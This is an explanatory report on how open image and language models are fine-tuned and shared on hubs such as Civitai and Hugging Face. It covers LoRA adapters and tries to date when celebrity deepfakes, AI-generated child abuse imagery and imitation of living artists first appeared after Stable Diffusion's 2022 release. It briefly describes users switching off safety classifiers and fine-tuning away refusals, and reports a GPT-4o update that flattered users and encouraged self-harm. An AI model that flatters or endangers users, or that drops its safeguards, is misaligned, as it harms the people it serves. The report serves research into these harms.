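# Which harms appear first when open image, video and language models are fine-tuned and shared

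## What is a community fine-tuning ecosystem?

A community fine-tuning ecosystem is the network of people, websites and programs through which the public adapts a generative image, video or language model after its developer releases it. Hobbyists train the model further on material they choose, upload the results to shared libraries and build on one another's uploads. Much of what they make is fan art. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found the tag "character" on half of the models at Civitai, the busiest library for image models, and "anime" on about a third. The same tools let people make sexual images of real women without their consent, or of children. Both the network and the model affect which of these misuses appears first after a release.

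The ecosystem for image models dates from August 2022, when Stability AI let anyone download Stable Diffusion, a program that turns a written description into a picture.

### Weights, checkpoints and adapters

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any given input. Training adjusts these weights. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and accept requests over the internet, as OpenAI did with its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, or it can publish the file. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter.

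Training a general-purpose model from scratch takes a large dataset and a great deal of computing, and *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that only a few organisations typically do it. Everyone else fine-tunes one of these base models, which means continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights and produces a complete new model, which image hobbyists call a checkpoint. Another method, which needs less computing, leaves the base model unchanged and trains an adapter, a small separate file that the user loads alongside it.

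An adapter works only with a base model. Strictly, it needs the exact version it was trained on, and its behaviour with any other version is undefined. On image hubs, people apply this rule more loosely because many checkpoints share an ancestor. Most of the ten most popular checkpoints on Civitai descend from two Stability AI models. Adapters outnumber checkpoints on Civitai by about 22 to 1. In January 2025, Wagner and Cetinic counted 221,304 adapters and 9,948 checkpoints there.

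Once other people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer's usual controls stop working, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains. Filters that screen requests or outputs are separate from the weights, so a user can leave them out. Further training can undo the refusals that the developer trained in, and thousands of language models now in circulation were fine-tuned for that purpose. The developer cannot see how people use the weights or recall them. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

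Stable Diffusion shows how little the usual precautions achieve in a community fine-tuning ecosystem. It came with a licence, a user agreement and a classifier to block images that platforms label NSFW ("not safe for work"), meaning sexual or graphic. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that anyone who had downloaded the system could switch the classifier off, and that the terms were in effect unenforceable. Terms still have some effect on companies that run a model for others. Stability AI prohibited sexually explicit use of its models from the end of July 2025, and Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) told users that the site was removing those models from its online generator. Copies on private computers could still run.

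### How LoRA makes adapters cheap

Most hobbyist adapters use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues devised it at Microsoft for large language models and described it in *LoRA* (2021), a year before Stable Diffusion was released.

Inside a neural network, much of the work is multiplication by matrices, which are large grids of weights. Full fine-tuning may change every entry in a matrix W. LoRA freezes W and learns a correction to it, which it builds from two thin matrices, B and A:

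W' = W + BA

Suppose W has 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, which makes 1,638,400 weights. Choose a rank of 8. B then has 1,280 rows and 8 columns, A has 8 rows and 1,280 columns, and their product is again a 1,280 × 1,280 grid that fits on top of W. Training has to find only the entries of B and A:

8 × (1,280 + 1,280) = 20,480

That is 1.25% of the original number. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as the rank times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions, while the full matrix needs the product of those dimensions. In this example, the saving would disappear only at rank 640.

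The correction is less flexible than a full update because it reduces every input to eight numbers, so it can change the output in at most eight independent directions. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to one task needs only a few directions, and their experiments supported this. For matrices in the language model GPT-3 with a full rank of 12,288, a rank of one or two could be enough. Training starts with B at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model and gradually moves away from it.

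LoRA made training cheaper, but it helped storage and sharing much more, and a hobby built on uploads and downloads depends on both. For GPT-3, the memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and it fell no further because the frozen model still has to stay in memory. The file to be saved and shared shrank ten-thousandfold, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions would take up 35 terabytes as full models, but only 354 gigabytes as one base model with a hundred adapters. A user can quickly swap one adapter for another, or permanently add BA to W to merge the base and adapter into a single checkpoint.

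Image adapters also need little data. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) describes LoRA learning a visual concept, such as a character, from a small set of pictures. The maker doesn't need a powerful computer either, because hubs sell training as a service. In its transparency report for 2024, Civitai said that 445,600 LoRAs were trained on its site and that training them brought in $300,600, or about 67 cents each. RunPod, which supplies the processors, quotes a Civitai engineer's figure of 868,069 for a single month, almost twice the total for 2024. The quotation is undated, so either the service grew very fast or the two figures count different things.

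### From the developer to the private user

Kamachee and colleagues describe the path of an open-weight model as a supply chain. The developer uploads the weights to a model hub, a website where users upload, find and download models and adapters. Modifiers download the model, fine-tune it and upload their versions to the same hub or another, where other people modify them again. A model from the hub can be built into an application, whose customers need no technical skill and may never learn which model they are using. Private users can also download it and run it at home, where no company sees the requests or the pictures. Some of the output then spreads through social media, forums and adult sites. Kamachee and colleagues treat developers and hubs as the bottlenecks because there are few of them compared with the people further along the chain.

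Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) measured parts of this chain in *Monet*. They searched eight hubs and, by the end of May 2026, had found 23,947 text-to-image models whose listings advertised something that hub policies prohibit or restrict, counting each version and copy separately. About 41% had a mirror on another hub. On the code-sharing site GitHub, 1,102 projects used such models, and two companies offered 3,930 of them as an online service that other programs could call.

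Because models are copied so much, deleting one at the source can leave copies available. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) followed the links to NSFW models that members of one online community posted. It reports that nearly all of them led to a single archive, and that 63% of the models shared there had disappeared from their original hub at least once while remaining downloadable. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes one such case, in which users re-uploaded models that Civitai had removed.

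The developer's terms also weaken when nobody is trying to evade them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reconstructs the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, linking each fine-tune to its parent. It finds that licences drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive ones over successive fine-tunes, and that the documentation gets shorter.

### Civitai and Hugging Face

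Hugging Face is a general repository that stores models, datasets and demonstrations for text, images and sound in version-controlled folders (Hugging Face, *Hub documentation*). Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than two million public models and half a million public datasets in 2025. theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* puts the number of public model repositories at 2.96 million by August 2026. Many of these models are derivatives of others. Constellation Research, quoting a later Hugging Face report, gives 151,448 derivatives for Alibaba's Qwen family of language models alone. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, while the top 200 account for almost half of all downloads.

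Justin Maier founded Civitai in 2022 as what he called a "passion project" for people sharing Stable Diffusion models. It specialises in images and, more recently, video. It had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million monthly visitors in November 2024, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Civitai, which had a staff of 22, reported 291.4 million downloads and 599.6 million images or videos made on the site in 2024. It also reported 320,300 newly published resources that year, more than the 232,164 that Wagner and Cetinic found for the site's whole history up to January 2025. Civitai and the researchers must have counted differently, perhaps because one model can have several versions.

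Civitai also works like a social network. Users tag models, react to pictures and comment on them, and tip each other in Buzz, a currency that sells at 1,000 to the dollar. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the site's changelog, mentions a leaderboard for top tippers and a page where creators can rank their own models by Buzz earned. Members of the site's creator programme can turn their earnings into money, or "earn, bank, and cash out", in the words of a Civitai notice.

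People who can't fine-tune a model can still get an adapter made by posting a bounty. They describe what they want, attach example pictures, set a deadline and offer Buzz. Others compete to supply it, and the requester picks one or more winners. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 public bounties from the feature's first 14 months, up to January 2025. Requesters had awarded 84% of them, and the most common requests were for tools, chiefly LoRAs, rather than finished pictures. The researchers found no bounty system on comparable image sites. In November 2026 Civitai added direct commissions, in which the site holds the buyer's Buzz until the buyer accepts the work.

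A hub often has little information about the models it stores, and moderators rely on the uploader's description, tags and sample pictures. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) examined 63,288 image LoRAs on one large platform and found detailed training records for fewer than a quarter. Civitai has changed its rules more than once under pressure from payment processors. It banned models of real people in 2025, as 404 Media reported in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, and moved mature content to a separate site in April 2026, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*.

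### Sexual content, abuse and imitation

Discussions of misuse on these hubs often run four different things together:

- Sexual content that depicts nobody real, such as a drawn character or an invented adult. Some countries permit it and others prohibit it.
- Sexual images of a real adult, made or shared without that person's consent. The usual term is non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII. A deepfake model, which is a model or adapter made to depict one identifiable real person, is a common tool for it.
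- AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM), made or altered with generative AI. Consent has no bearing on it.
- Non-sexual imitation of a person or an artist, such as a politician's face in an invented scene or a living illustrator's style. The possible harms are deception and lost income.

An NSFW label records how explicit a picture is, but not whether the person in it exists or consented. Studies also set the threshold for NSFW differently. Civitai rates images from PG to XXX. Ghosh and colleagues count everything rated R or above as NSFW, while Wagner and Cetinic, when comparing pictures of women and men, count everything above PG, which includes revealing clothes and light gore. In 2023, when the press reported that 60% of Civitai's images were NSFW, the company replied that less than 20% of posted content was "PG-13 or above", according to Goldman's *I interviewed the founder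 of Civitai*. The 60% figure came from a sample of 50,000 images, and the company objected that the sample predated the public launch of its image generator.

Totals for "harmful" models also need care because they depend on what each study counts. Three quarters of the models that Wang and colleagues collected fall under sex and nudity, but their definition of harmful covers anything that at least one major hub restricts. The largest group, 17,499 models, consists of sexualised poses, camera angles and props. The same category includes 1,105 models that place minors in sexual contexts. Real-person likeness and intellectual property have their own categories, and one model can belong to several. Kamachee and colleagues use NSFW activity as a stand-in for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) when they study which video models people misuse. They state this assumption openly, and it is reasonable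 for comparing models, but it cannot give the number of victims. They also count child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as part of NCII, so a date or total for NCII may already include CSAM.

Civitai separately flags models of identifiable people, but the flag doesn't indicate whether a model is used for sexual content. Wagner and Cetinic found this flag on about 15% of adapters. Even if an adapter of an actress has only red-carpet portraits on its page, someone could use it to make a fan collage or abusive pornography. Civitai has no record of which, because users generate the images later and elsewhere.

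## How can one tell which harm came first?

The upload date of an adapter shows when strangers could start to misuse it. It doesn't show when anyone first came to harm, and at least five events could reasonably count as the moment a harm emerged:

- A demonstration. Someone shows that a model can produce the material, perhaps in a safety test.
- A shared tool. Someone publishes a model, an adapter or a guide with which others can produce it.
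- A first known victim. Someone recognises a real person in the material.
- Steady volume. People make or share the material month after month.
- Official recognition. The police, a regulator or a legislature confirm the problem or act on it.

Which of two harms came first can depend on the event used to date them. If that event is the first shared tool, the known dates put deepfake models before AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) dates the earliest Civitai model tagged "Celebrity" to November 2022. The Internet Watch Foundation, the British body that finds CSAM online and has it removed, published *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* in 2023. The report mentions a widely shared guide from early 2023 on making such imagery with AI.

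AI-generated CSAM comes first if harms are dated by their official recognition in Britain. A law on indecent "pseudo-photographs" of children already covered realistic AI images, and in July 2023 the National Crime Agency confirmed "a handful of cases", according to IWF (2023). For deepfakes of adults, Hawkins and colleagues describe a law against sharing them, but in 2025 the government was still planning to make it a crime to create sexually explicit ones.

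It is harder to establish when someone was first victimized, because the people depicted may never see the pictures. Specialists can also miss the first case. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that analysts can often tell an image is synthetic only because they know the child and know that the event never happened.

Dating a harm by when it reached a steady volume requires choosing a threshold and a unit. Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 2,400 new "Celebrity" models on Civitai in December 2024. IWF counted 20,254 AI-generated images, most of them not criminal, on one forum in September 2023. Comparing the two counts makes little sense because a single model can produce any number of images.

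A fair comparison dates both harms by the same kind of event. The sharing of a tool is the easiest event to date because uploads and posts carry timestamps, but a tool is only evidence that people could do harm with it.

### Onset and first observation

The onset of a misuse is the date it actually began. Its first observation is the date someone first recorded it, and this is usually the only date that researchers have. If the misuse depends on a particular model, they also know that it cannot have begun before the model's release:

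release ≤ onset ≤ first observation

When the onset of a harm is known only to fall between two dates, statisticians call it interval-censored. Onset here means the start of misuse with the new model. People were already making fake sexual images with Photoshop, as Hawkins and colleagues point out, and the Internet Watch Foundation had long seen manipulated images of famous children.

A harm begins sometime between the day it becomes possible and the day someone first observes it. One can therefore be certain that harm A began before harm B only if someone observed A before B became possible. Two misuses of the same model usually become possible on the same day, in which case the dates of first observation can't establish which began first, however far apart they are.

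Further evidence can narrow an interval. If people searched thoroughly for B until some date and found nothing, B probably began after that date. A lack of records is much weaker evidence when nobody was looking. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists mistaking missing data for an absence of harm among four common problems with incident counts.

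### Dating deepfake models and AI-generated CSAM

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Civitai's first "Celebrity" model dates from November, but the site only opened that month, so it could not have held an earlier one. Someone may have trained a deepfake model in September and kept it private or shared it on a forum. The harm began sometime in those three months, and Civitai's records don't show whether it was early or late in that period.

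For AI-generated CSAM, the date of first observation depends on when IWF started looking. IWF says it began monitoring AI in early 2023. Its analysts saw their first examples that spring, and its hotline began recording reports of them in May. IWF says it investigated 29 reports between 24 May and 30 June and confirmed AI-generated abuse imagery at seven web addresses. The harm therefore began between August 2022 and spring 2023.

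The two intervals overlap from August to November 2022. If offenders made the first AI-generated CSAM in September and a hobbyist trained the first deepfake model in October, Civitai and IWF could still have the same records they have now. The gap of about half a year between the two first observations may exist only because deepfake models were easier to find, since Civitai displays its uploads to everyone and offenders hide theirs.

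Other evidence, though weak, suggests that AI-generated CSAM began well before IWF saw it. *Unveiling AI's Threats to Child Protection* (2025) searched an index of forums on the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software, and found 1,325 posts about AI from 2022. The search covered the whole year and any mention of AI, so some posts may predate Stable Diffusion or have nothing to do with making images.

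*Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023) provides stronger evidence, citing an internal study by Thorn, a child-safety organisation, of communities dedicated to child sexual abuse. Photorealistic computer-generated material made up less than 1% of the files in the study's sample, but the share had risen consistently since August 2022. If that is right, AI-generated CSAM was circulating within months of Stable Diffusion's release, perhaps before Civitai opened, and the order of the two harms remains unknown.

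### What the sources can and cannot date

Each kind of source supplies a different date, and each date can be later than the onset for its own reasons.

| Source | Date it supplies | Why the onset may be earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Upload of a model | The maker may have used it privately or shared it elsewhere first |
| Forum | Post or thread | Members may have talked in private chats first |
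| Hotline | Receipt or assessment of a report | Someone has to come across the material and report it |
| Press | Publication of a story | A reporter has to hear of the case and confirm it |
| Incident database | Event described in a news story | Earlier cases may never have reached the news |

Hub records have precise timestamps and include ordinary hobbyists who never make the news, but they contain only public uploads. Hawkins and colleagues warn that they could not see models that people kept or shared privately, and that offenders usually share CSAM in more restricted places. Hub records may therefore make celebrity deepfakes seem to come first even if they didn't.

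Uploaders also choose their own tags. Only 46 of the study's 34,439 "Celebrity" models were tagged "nsfw", but Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a good reason to omit the tag. The count may also miss deleted models, and older models have had more time to be deleted, which can make growth look steeper than it was. Anyone who repeated the count on the site after Civitai banned models of real people in 2025 would get a different history.

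Forum threads give researchers a closer view of the people who make abusive material, and they can appear before any complaint. But one forum may not represent others. The forum that IWF studied in September 2023 leaned towards less explicit imagery and images of girls, and a few regular contributors had posted large batches. Counts of posts can also mislead, because people can discuss a technique long before they succeed with it, or without ever trying it.

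Trained hotline staff check the reports they receive, so their confirmed cases are more reliable than a forum boast or a tag. But the first reports to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) came mostly from members of the public, who had to come across the material by chance. The IWF's remit excludes encrypted chats, other peer-to-peer networks and most content behind a paywall. Some pages also disappeared before anyone could review them, so the IWF could say only that between 93 and 104 reports contained AI content.

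Fifteen of those reports led to confirmed AI-generated CSAM. When IWF searched a single forum itself, it found 2,978 criminal images from one month. A report can cover many images, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but anyone relying on public reports alone would have badly underestimated the volume.

Press reports and incident databases share most of their biases, because the databases are largely built from the news. According to *Scheming in the wild* (2026), news stories are likely to favour events that are new, emotive or measurably harmful, and a report can take days, weeks or months to enter a database. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, covers only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media, almost all from reports in English. One prolific contributor may supply many of the reports on a single incident.

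These habits could distort the apparent order of harms. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) explains that databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up gradually rarely appear. A fake nude of a schoolgirl can make the news within days, but an illustrator who loses a little work each month to imitations of her style has no single event to report, even if her losses began earlier. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) reports that the databases also over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies, which makes them poorly suited to tracking harms from adapters made by anonymous hobbyists.

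Entries in an incident database can also describe different kinds of events. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found twelve entries from 2025. Six concerned individual people, three were safety tests, and three were composite accounts covering many people. Together they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Someone using the database to find out when this harm first appeared could pick an entry of any of the three kinds without noticing the difference.

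### Why rising counts can mislead

If steady volume is the test, one needs to know what made the volume rise. Mengesha and colleagues separate three factors that a raw count combines. In simplified form:

reports = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms that someone reports

The number of reported harms depends partly on exposure, meaning the opportunity for harm (such as the number of people using a model), and partly on the share of cases found. If a hub doubles its users and a hotline triples the share of cases it finds, reports rise sixfold, even though each user is no more likely to do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows a large rise since 2021 in monthly incidents involving AI-generated content, but its figures come from a monitor that follows the news, so greater press attention can raise them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that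 such counts can also fall later, because routine events attract less coverage.

Civitai's overall growth affects how to interpret its number of "Celebrity" models. Civitai reported 320,300 new resources for 2024, an average of about 26,700 a month. If both counts used the same unit, December's 2,400 "Celebrity" models would be about 9% of a typical month's uploads. Showing that interest in deepfakes had grown faster than the site would require the same percentage for earlier months.

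Posts on the dark-web forums rose from 1,325 in 2022 to 15,425 in 2024, while the number of forums rose from 10 to 14. The average per forum therefore rose from about 130 to 1,100, which suggests that new forums explain only a small part of the increase. More members or better indexing might explain some of the rest.

More searching can have an even larger effect. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child sexual exploitation in the United States, received 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 (Kamachee and colleagues) and more than 1.5 million in 2025 (NCMEC, *The Work Never Stops*, 2026). Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning pictures and videos from the web that it intended to use to train its models. These reports were connected with AI because of the purpose of the scan, and the files need not have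 been AI-generated.

People have also misread the reporting figures. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated CSAM, refers to more than 440,000 reports "of AI-generated material" in the first half of 2025. Riana Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, had already doubted that reading. She later passed on Bloomberg's finding that Amazon's reports flagged known abuse material of real victims. But when Amazon had people review the files, 99.6% were false positives. Amazon confirmed 4,376 reports and retracted the other 1,093,671.

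Without Amazon's scan, the total for 2025 is still over 400,000, but EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* stresses that these are tips, many of which do not establish what part AI played. NCMEC counted just over 7,000 reports about users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM. Like a new scan, a change in the law can raise the number of reports. After the United States widened the duty to report child sex trafficking, such reports from online platforms rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, which NCMEC attributes to the new requirement.

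Percentages avoid some of these problems only if one knows what they are percentages of. In the study by Hawkins and colleagues, deepfake models make up 7.3% of Stable Diffusion variants, 29% of variants of Flux (an image model from August 2024), and 44.3% of the Flux LoRAs uploaded to Civitai in December 2024. The 7.3% is an average across two hubs, Civitai (11%) and Hugging Face (0.3%). The study left out models with few downloads, so these are shares of the models people used, not of all uploads.

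Comparing downloads requires a time period as well as a denominator. Civitai shows a model's lifetime total and Hugging Face shows only the monthly figure, so the same model would usually look more popular on Civitai. The deepfake versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux had similar totals on Civitai, at 759,049 and 721,705. But Flux had been out for about five months, while Civitai had hosted Stable Diffusion models for more than two years, so people were downloading the Flux deepfake models about five times as fast.

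## What misuse appeared in the first months after Stable Diffusion's release?

Within days of Stable Diffusion's public release on 22 August 2022, people were using it to make fake nudes of celebrities and to imitate living artists. Both needed only a typed description, because the model's training data included many pictures of famous people and works by popular artists. Private people and lesser-known artists were harder to copy until September, when hobbyists gained a cheap way to fine-tune the model on a few pictures.

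### The leak before the release

Stability AI released the model in stages, so misuse could begin before the public release on 22 August. By 10 August, more than 10,000 beta testers were making 1.7 million images a day, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. They used the model through a server on the chat service Discord and didn't need the weights. The news site ActuIA reported that the company was now also offering the weights to about 1,000 researchers. 80 Level, a site for game developers, described the restriction to researchers as a precaution against misuse. Two of the model's creators, Rombach and Esser, later replaced the research licence, which had forbidden recipients to share the weights without consent (*Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*, 2022).

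Someone leaked the weights anyway. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn*, dates the incident to 17 August, five days before the public release. ActuIA also reports that people used leaked weights to make nude images of celebrities before the release, but it gives no day. The database relies on a single news story about the model's first week, and ActuIA may have drawn on the same story, so the order of events is more certain than the date. An automatic classifier filed the entry under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, so a search of the database by category for sexual abuse could miss it.

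The leak probably gave people nearly the finished model. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* recommended a version that differed from the researchers' version by "a few extra training steps", and the leaked file seems to have been the researchers' version. Of the two misuses, imitating a famous painter's style could have started earlier. Beta testers could have asked for it before anyone outside the project had the weights, which people needed to make sexual images on a private computer.

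### Celebrity nudes and the first bans

On 24 August Reddit banned three communities devoted to NSFW images made with Stable Diffusion. The technologist and writer Andy Baio described the bans that week in *Opening the Pandora's Box of AI Art* (2022). He thought that a rush of fake celebrity nudes had "presumably" led to all three. He reproduced the notice for one community, in which Reddit cited its rule against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The notice supports his explanation for that community, but the other two may have contained similar images, or sexual images of invented people that Reddit banned as a precaution.

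These are the first communities of their kind with a firm date. It is unknown whether they formed in the two days after the release or during the leak, or how many people's likenesses their members used. The OECD's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Used for Non-Consensual Pornography and Misinformation* (2022) is also dated 24 August. A program wrote its summary from news coverage, so the summary doesn't independently confirm what happened. It also mentions misinformation but describes no particular case of it.

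Celebrities were the easiest targets because the base model could already generate their faces. Baio pointed out that Stable Diffusion could combine a recognisable celebrity with nudity, unlike DALL-E 2 or Midjourney, a commercial generator that kept its weights private. Kamachee and colleagues find that the first people to misuse Stable Diffusion for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) mostly targeted celebrities.

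### Imitating artists by name

Baio's article also documents the other candidate for the first misuse, imitating living artists. NightCafe, a commercial image service, had already adopted Stable Diffusion and was showing customers a list of artists' names to add to their requests. Several of the artists were alive, including Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes for games, and Simon Stålenhag, who had spoken out against the practice. Reddit treated celebrity nudes as a breach of its rules, but NightCafe offered imitation as a feature, so there was no ban that week that could be used to date it.

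Some artists were worried before the release. On 14 August the illustrator RJ Palmer posted about a new generator whose art looked entirely human-made and wrote, "As an artist I am extremely concerned." As quoted in Dazed, the post doesn't name the generator or any artist it imitated, so it is evidence of alarm about competition from AI, but not that anyone had copied a particular person's work.

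The evidence for Rutkowski is much better. *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (MIT Technology Review, 16 September 2022) reported that his name had appeared in about 93,000 prompts, the descriptions that users type. The figure came from Lexica, a website that tracked more than 10 million Stable Diffusion images and prompts. Picasso, Michelangelo and Leonardo da Vinci each appeared in about 2,000 prompts or fewer.

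If each prompt produced one image, nearly 1% of the images on Lexica came from prompts that used Rutkowski's name, a large share for one living artist. The total number of imitations was probably much larger than the number on Lexica. At the pace of the beta test, users would have made 10 million images in about six days, so Lexica could have held only a fraction of the model's output.

A name in a prompt shows that someone wanted the style, but not that the picture fooled a buyer or lost Rutkowski a commission. The harm he could already describe was confusion about who had made what. When he searched for his own work, he found pictures with his name on them that he hadn't made, and he expected that in a year his real work would be impossible to find. Hyperallergic's *He’s Bigger Than Picasso on AI Platforms, and He Hates It* reports the same problem and his complaint that nobody had asked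 artists for permission. Lost income was still a fear, and he told MIT Technology Review that the technology was "starting to look like a threat to our careers".

People could also imitate him without Stable Diffusion. Disco Diffusion, an earlier generator, had included his name in an example prompt, and Midjourney users had typed it thousands of times. Stable Diffusion can't have started the practice, though it made it cheaper and more common.

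### DreamBooth reaches people the model didn't know

A base model can depict only what appears often enough in its training data. Baio tried to make portraits of himself when Stable Diffusion came out and failed, although many photographs of him are online. He notes in *Invasive Diffusion* (2022) that the model drew Charlize Theron well but struggled with Danny DeVito. So for the first two weeks, mainly very famous people were at risk of being depicted from a typed description.

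Google announced DreamBooth on 26 August, four days after Stable Diffusion's release. The technique fine-tunes an image model on as few as three to five pictures of a person, object or style, teaching it to associate them with a keyword. Users can then include the keyword in a prompt to generate the new subject in whatever scene they describe. Google's researchers withheld their code because "malicious parties" might use such images to mislead people. Eleven days after the announcement, an engineer at Amazon's cloud-computing company published a version for Stable Diffusion that anyone could use.

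Other programmers soon made it faster and easier to run. By the start of November, when his article came out, Baio could train a model of his own face in about 20 minutes for 40 cents. Hugging Face's library of user-made concepts, which anyone could add to, already held more than 700 models.

Hollie Mengert, an illustrator in Los Angeles, learned around the end of October that one of these models imitated her style. A hobbyist had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 32 of her illustrations, made her name the keyword and published the checkpoint under an open licence. The training took about two and a half hours and cost less than $2. He had not known her work before offering to help another user, who had been trying to fine-tune a model on it with poor results. Someone was therefore trying to copy Mengert's style before the first public record of it.

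Mengert told Baio that she would have refused permission, and that she could not have granted it for all the pictures because clients such as Disney owned some of them. She thought that the model captured surface features such as brush textures but missed the characters and expressions that got her hired. She was most troubled that the model carried her name. After Baio told him this, the hobbyist renamed the model and added a note that she had no connection with it. Two days later he released a model trained on another living artist's work.

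He defended the practice by arguing that the law doesn't protect a style. He also thought it inconsistent to accept Stable Diffusion but object to a fine-tune, since he believed both helped destroy the existing industry. But when Baio asked whether an artist should have a say, he conceded that this case was different because it used an artist's own work to replace them. The distinction matters for dating the harm, because Rutkowski was one of many artists whose work went into a general model, whereas Mengert's imitator had to choose her, collect her pictures and publish a fine-tune with her name on it.

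The same division applies to sexual images. The base model could already depict celebrities, just as it could imitate Rutkowski, but it needed fine-tuning to depict a classmate or former partner, as it did to imitate Mengert. Kamachee and colleagues write that, with DreamBooth, photographs from social media or a school yearbook were enough to target someone. Baio predicted that people would make models of their exes and co-workers and combine them with the sexual fine-tunes that were beginning to appear. His article shows that the tools existed in early November, but he reported no such case, so it doesn't establish when the first private person was targeted.

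Abusers could also target private people without fine-tuning a model. Programs built on Stable Diffusion could redraw part of an existing photograph, a technique called inpainting, and Kamachee and colleagues report that people used it to turn ordinary pictures of specific people into sexual ones. An abuser with one photograph might not have needed DreamBooth. Unlike inpainting, DreamBooth produced a reusable model of a person, which its maker could share with strangers.

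The first figures on private victims are consistent with a later rise. ActiveFence, a company that monitors online abuse, estimated that discussion threads about creating NCII of private individuals rose by 400%, or fivefold, between 2022 and 2023. Kamachee and colleagues quote this estimate without the number of threads, so it doesn't show how common they were. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found that by early 2026, 55.8% of the 24,105 sexual images and videos it identified on one forum depicted people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. But a major site in the earlier research allowed only celebrities as targets, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

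### Civitai opens and Stability AI changes the model

People were sharing models of real people before Civitai existed. Baio lists models of K-pop singers among those that had become popular on Reddit in the week before his article. These models appeared between Stable Diffusion's release in August and Civitai's first "Celebrity" model in November. Nothing in Baio's account suggests that they were sexual, so it doesn't establish when sexual deepfake models began.

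Civitai hosted such models permanently and made them searchable. Wagner and Cetinic's records from the site begin in late November 2022, and Civitai rated 41% of the images from January 2023 above PG. That measure is broad and can't be used to identify victims, but it suggests that sexualised images were common on the site within about two months of its opening.

Stability AI released version 2 of Stable Diffusion three months after the first version, in the same month that Civitai opened. Fortune (2022) reported on 30 November that the new version made celebrity and NSFW images harder to produce and no longer let users ask for pictures in the style of particular artists. Fortune (2023) later said that the changes followed reports of celebrity nudes.

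By then users could restore what the developer removed. People had first copied Rutkowski by typing his name into prompts, and that autumn he joined other artists in asking Stability AI to take their work out of its models. Harrison Dupré, in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System*, reports that someone then fine-tuned a model specifically to imitate him. Mengert had also been the subject of a fine-tune.

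### The artists and Getty go to court

In January 2023 the artists Sarah Andersen, Karla Ortiz and Kelly McKernan sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt in San Francisco, on behalf of themselves and other artists. The picture agency Getty Images announced legal action against Stability AI the same month. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Are A.I. Image Generators Violating Copyright Laws?*, Getty complained that Stability AI had copied millions of Getty's pictures and ignored the chance to license them. *Artists and visual media company sue AI image generator for copyright breach* (Grant, 2023) presented the two cases as attempts to settle the legal status of AI-generated images.

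The lawsuits are poor evidence of when imitation began. They mainly concern a developer's use of pictures for training, which happened before the release, and neither targets hobbyists such as the one who copied Mengert. Training could infringe copyright even if nobody used the model to imitate a living artist, and imitating a style can be legal.

Court rulings on the developers' conduct have been mixed. In August 2024 a US federal judge let the artists' main copyright claims against the companies proceed, without deciding whether they were right. In London, Getty dropped its claim about the training itself during the trial. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's remaining copyright claim because the model's weights did not store copies of its pictures, but found a limited infringement of its trade marks in images that reproduced its watermarks.

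The cases also don't measure lost income. McKernan told Fortune (2023) in August, a year after the release, of being $200 short on rent while others profited from the work. This is much closer to an economic harm than anything Rutkowski described in September 2022, but one artist's finances can't show how much of the shortfall AI caused.

### Which of the two came first

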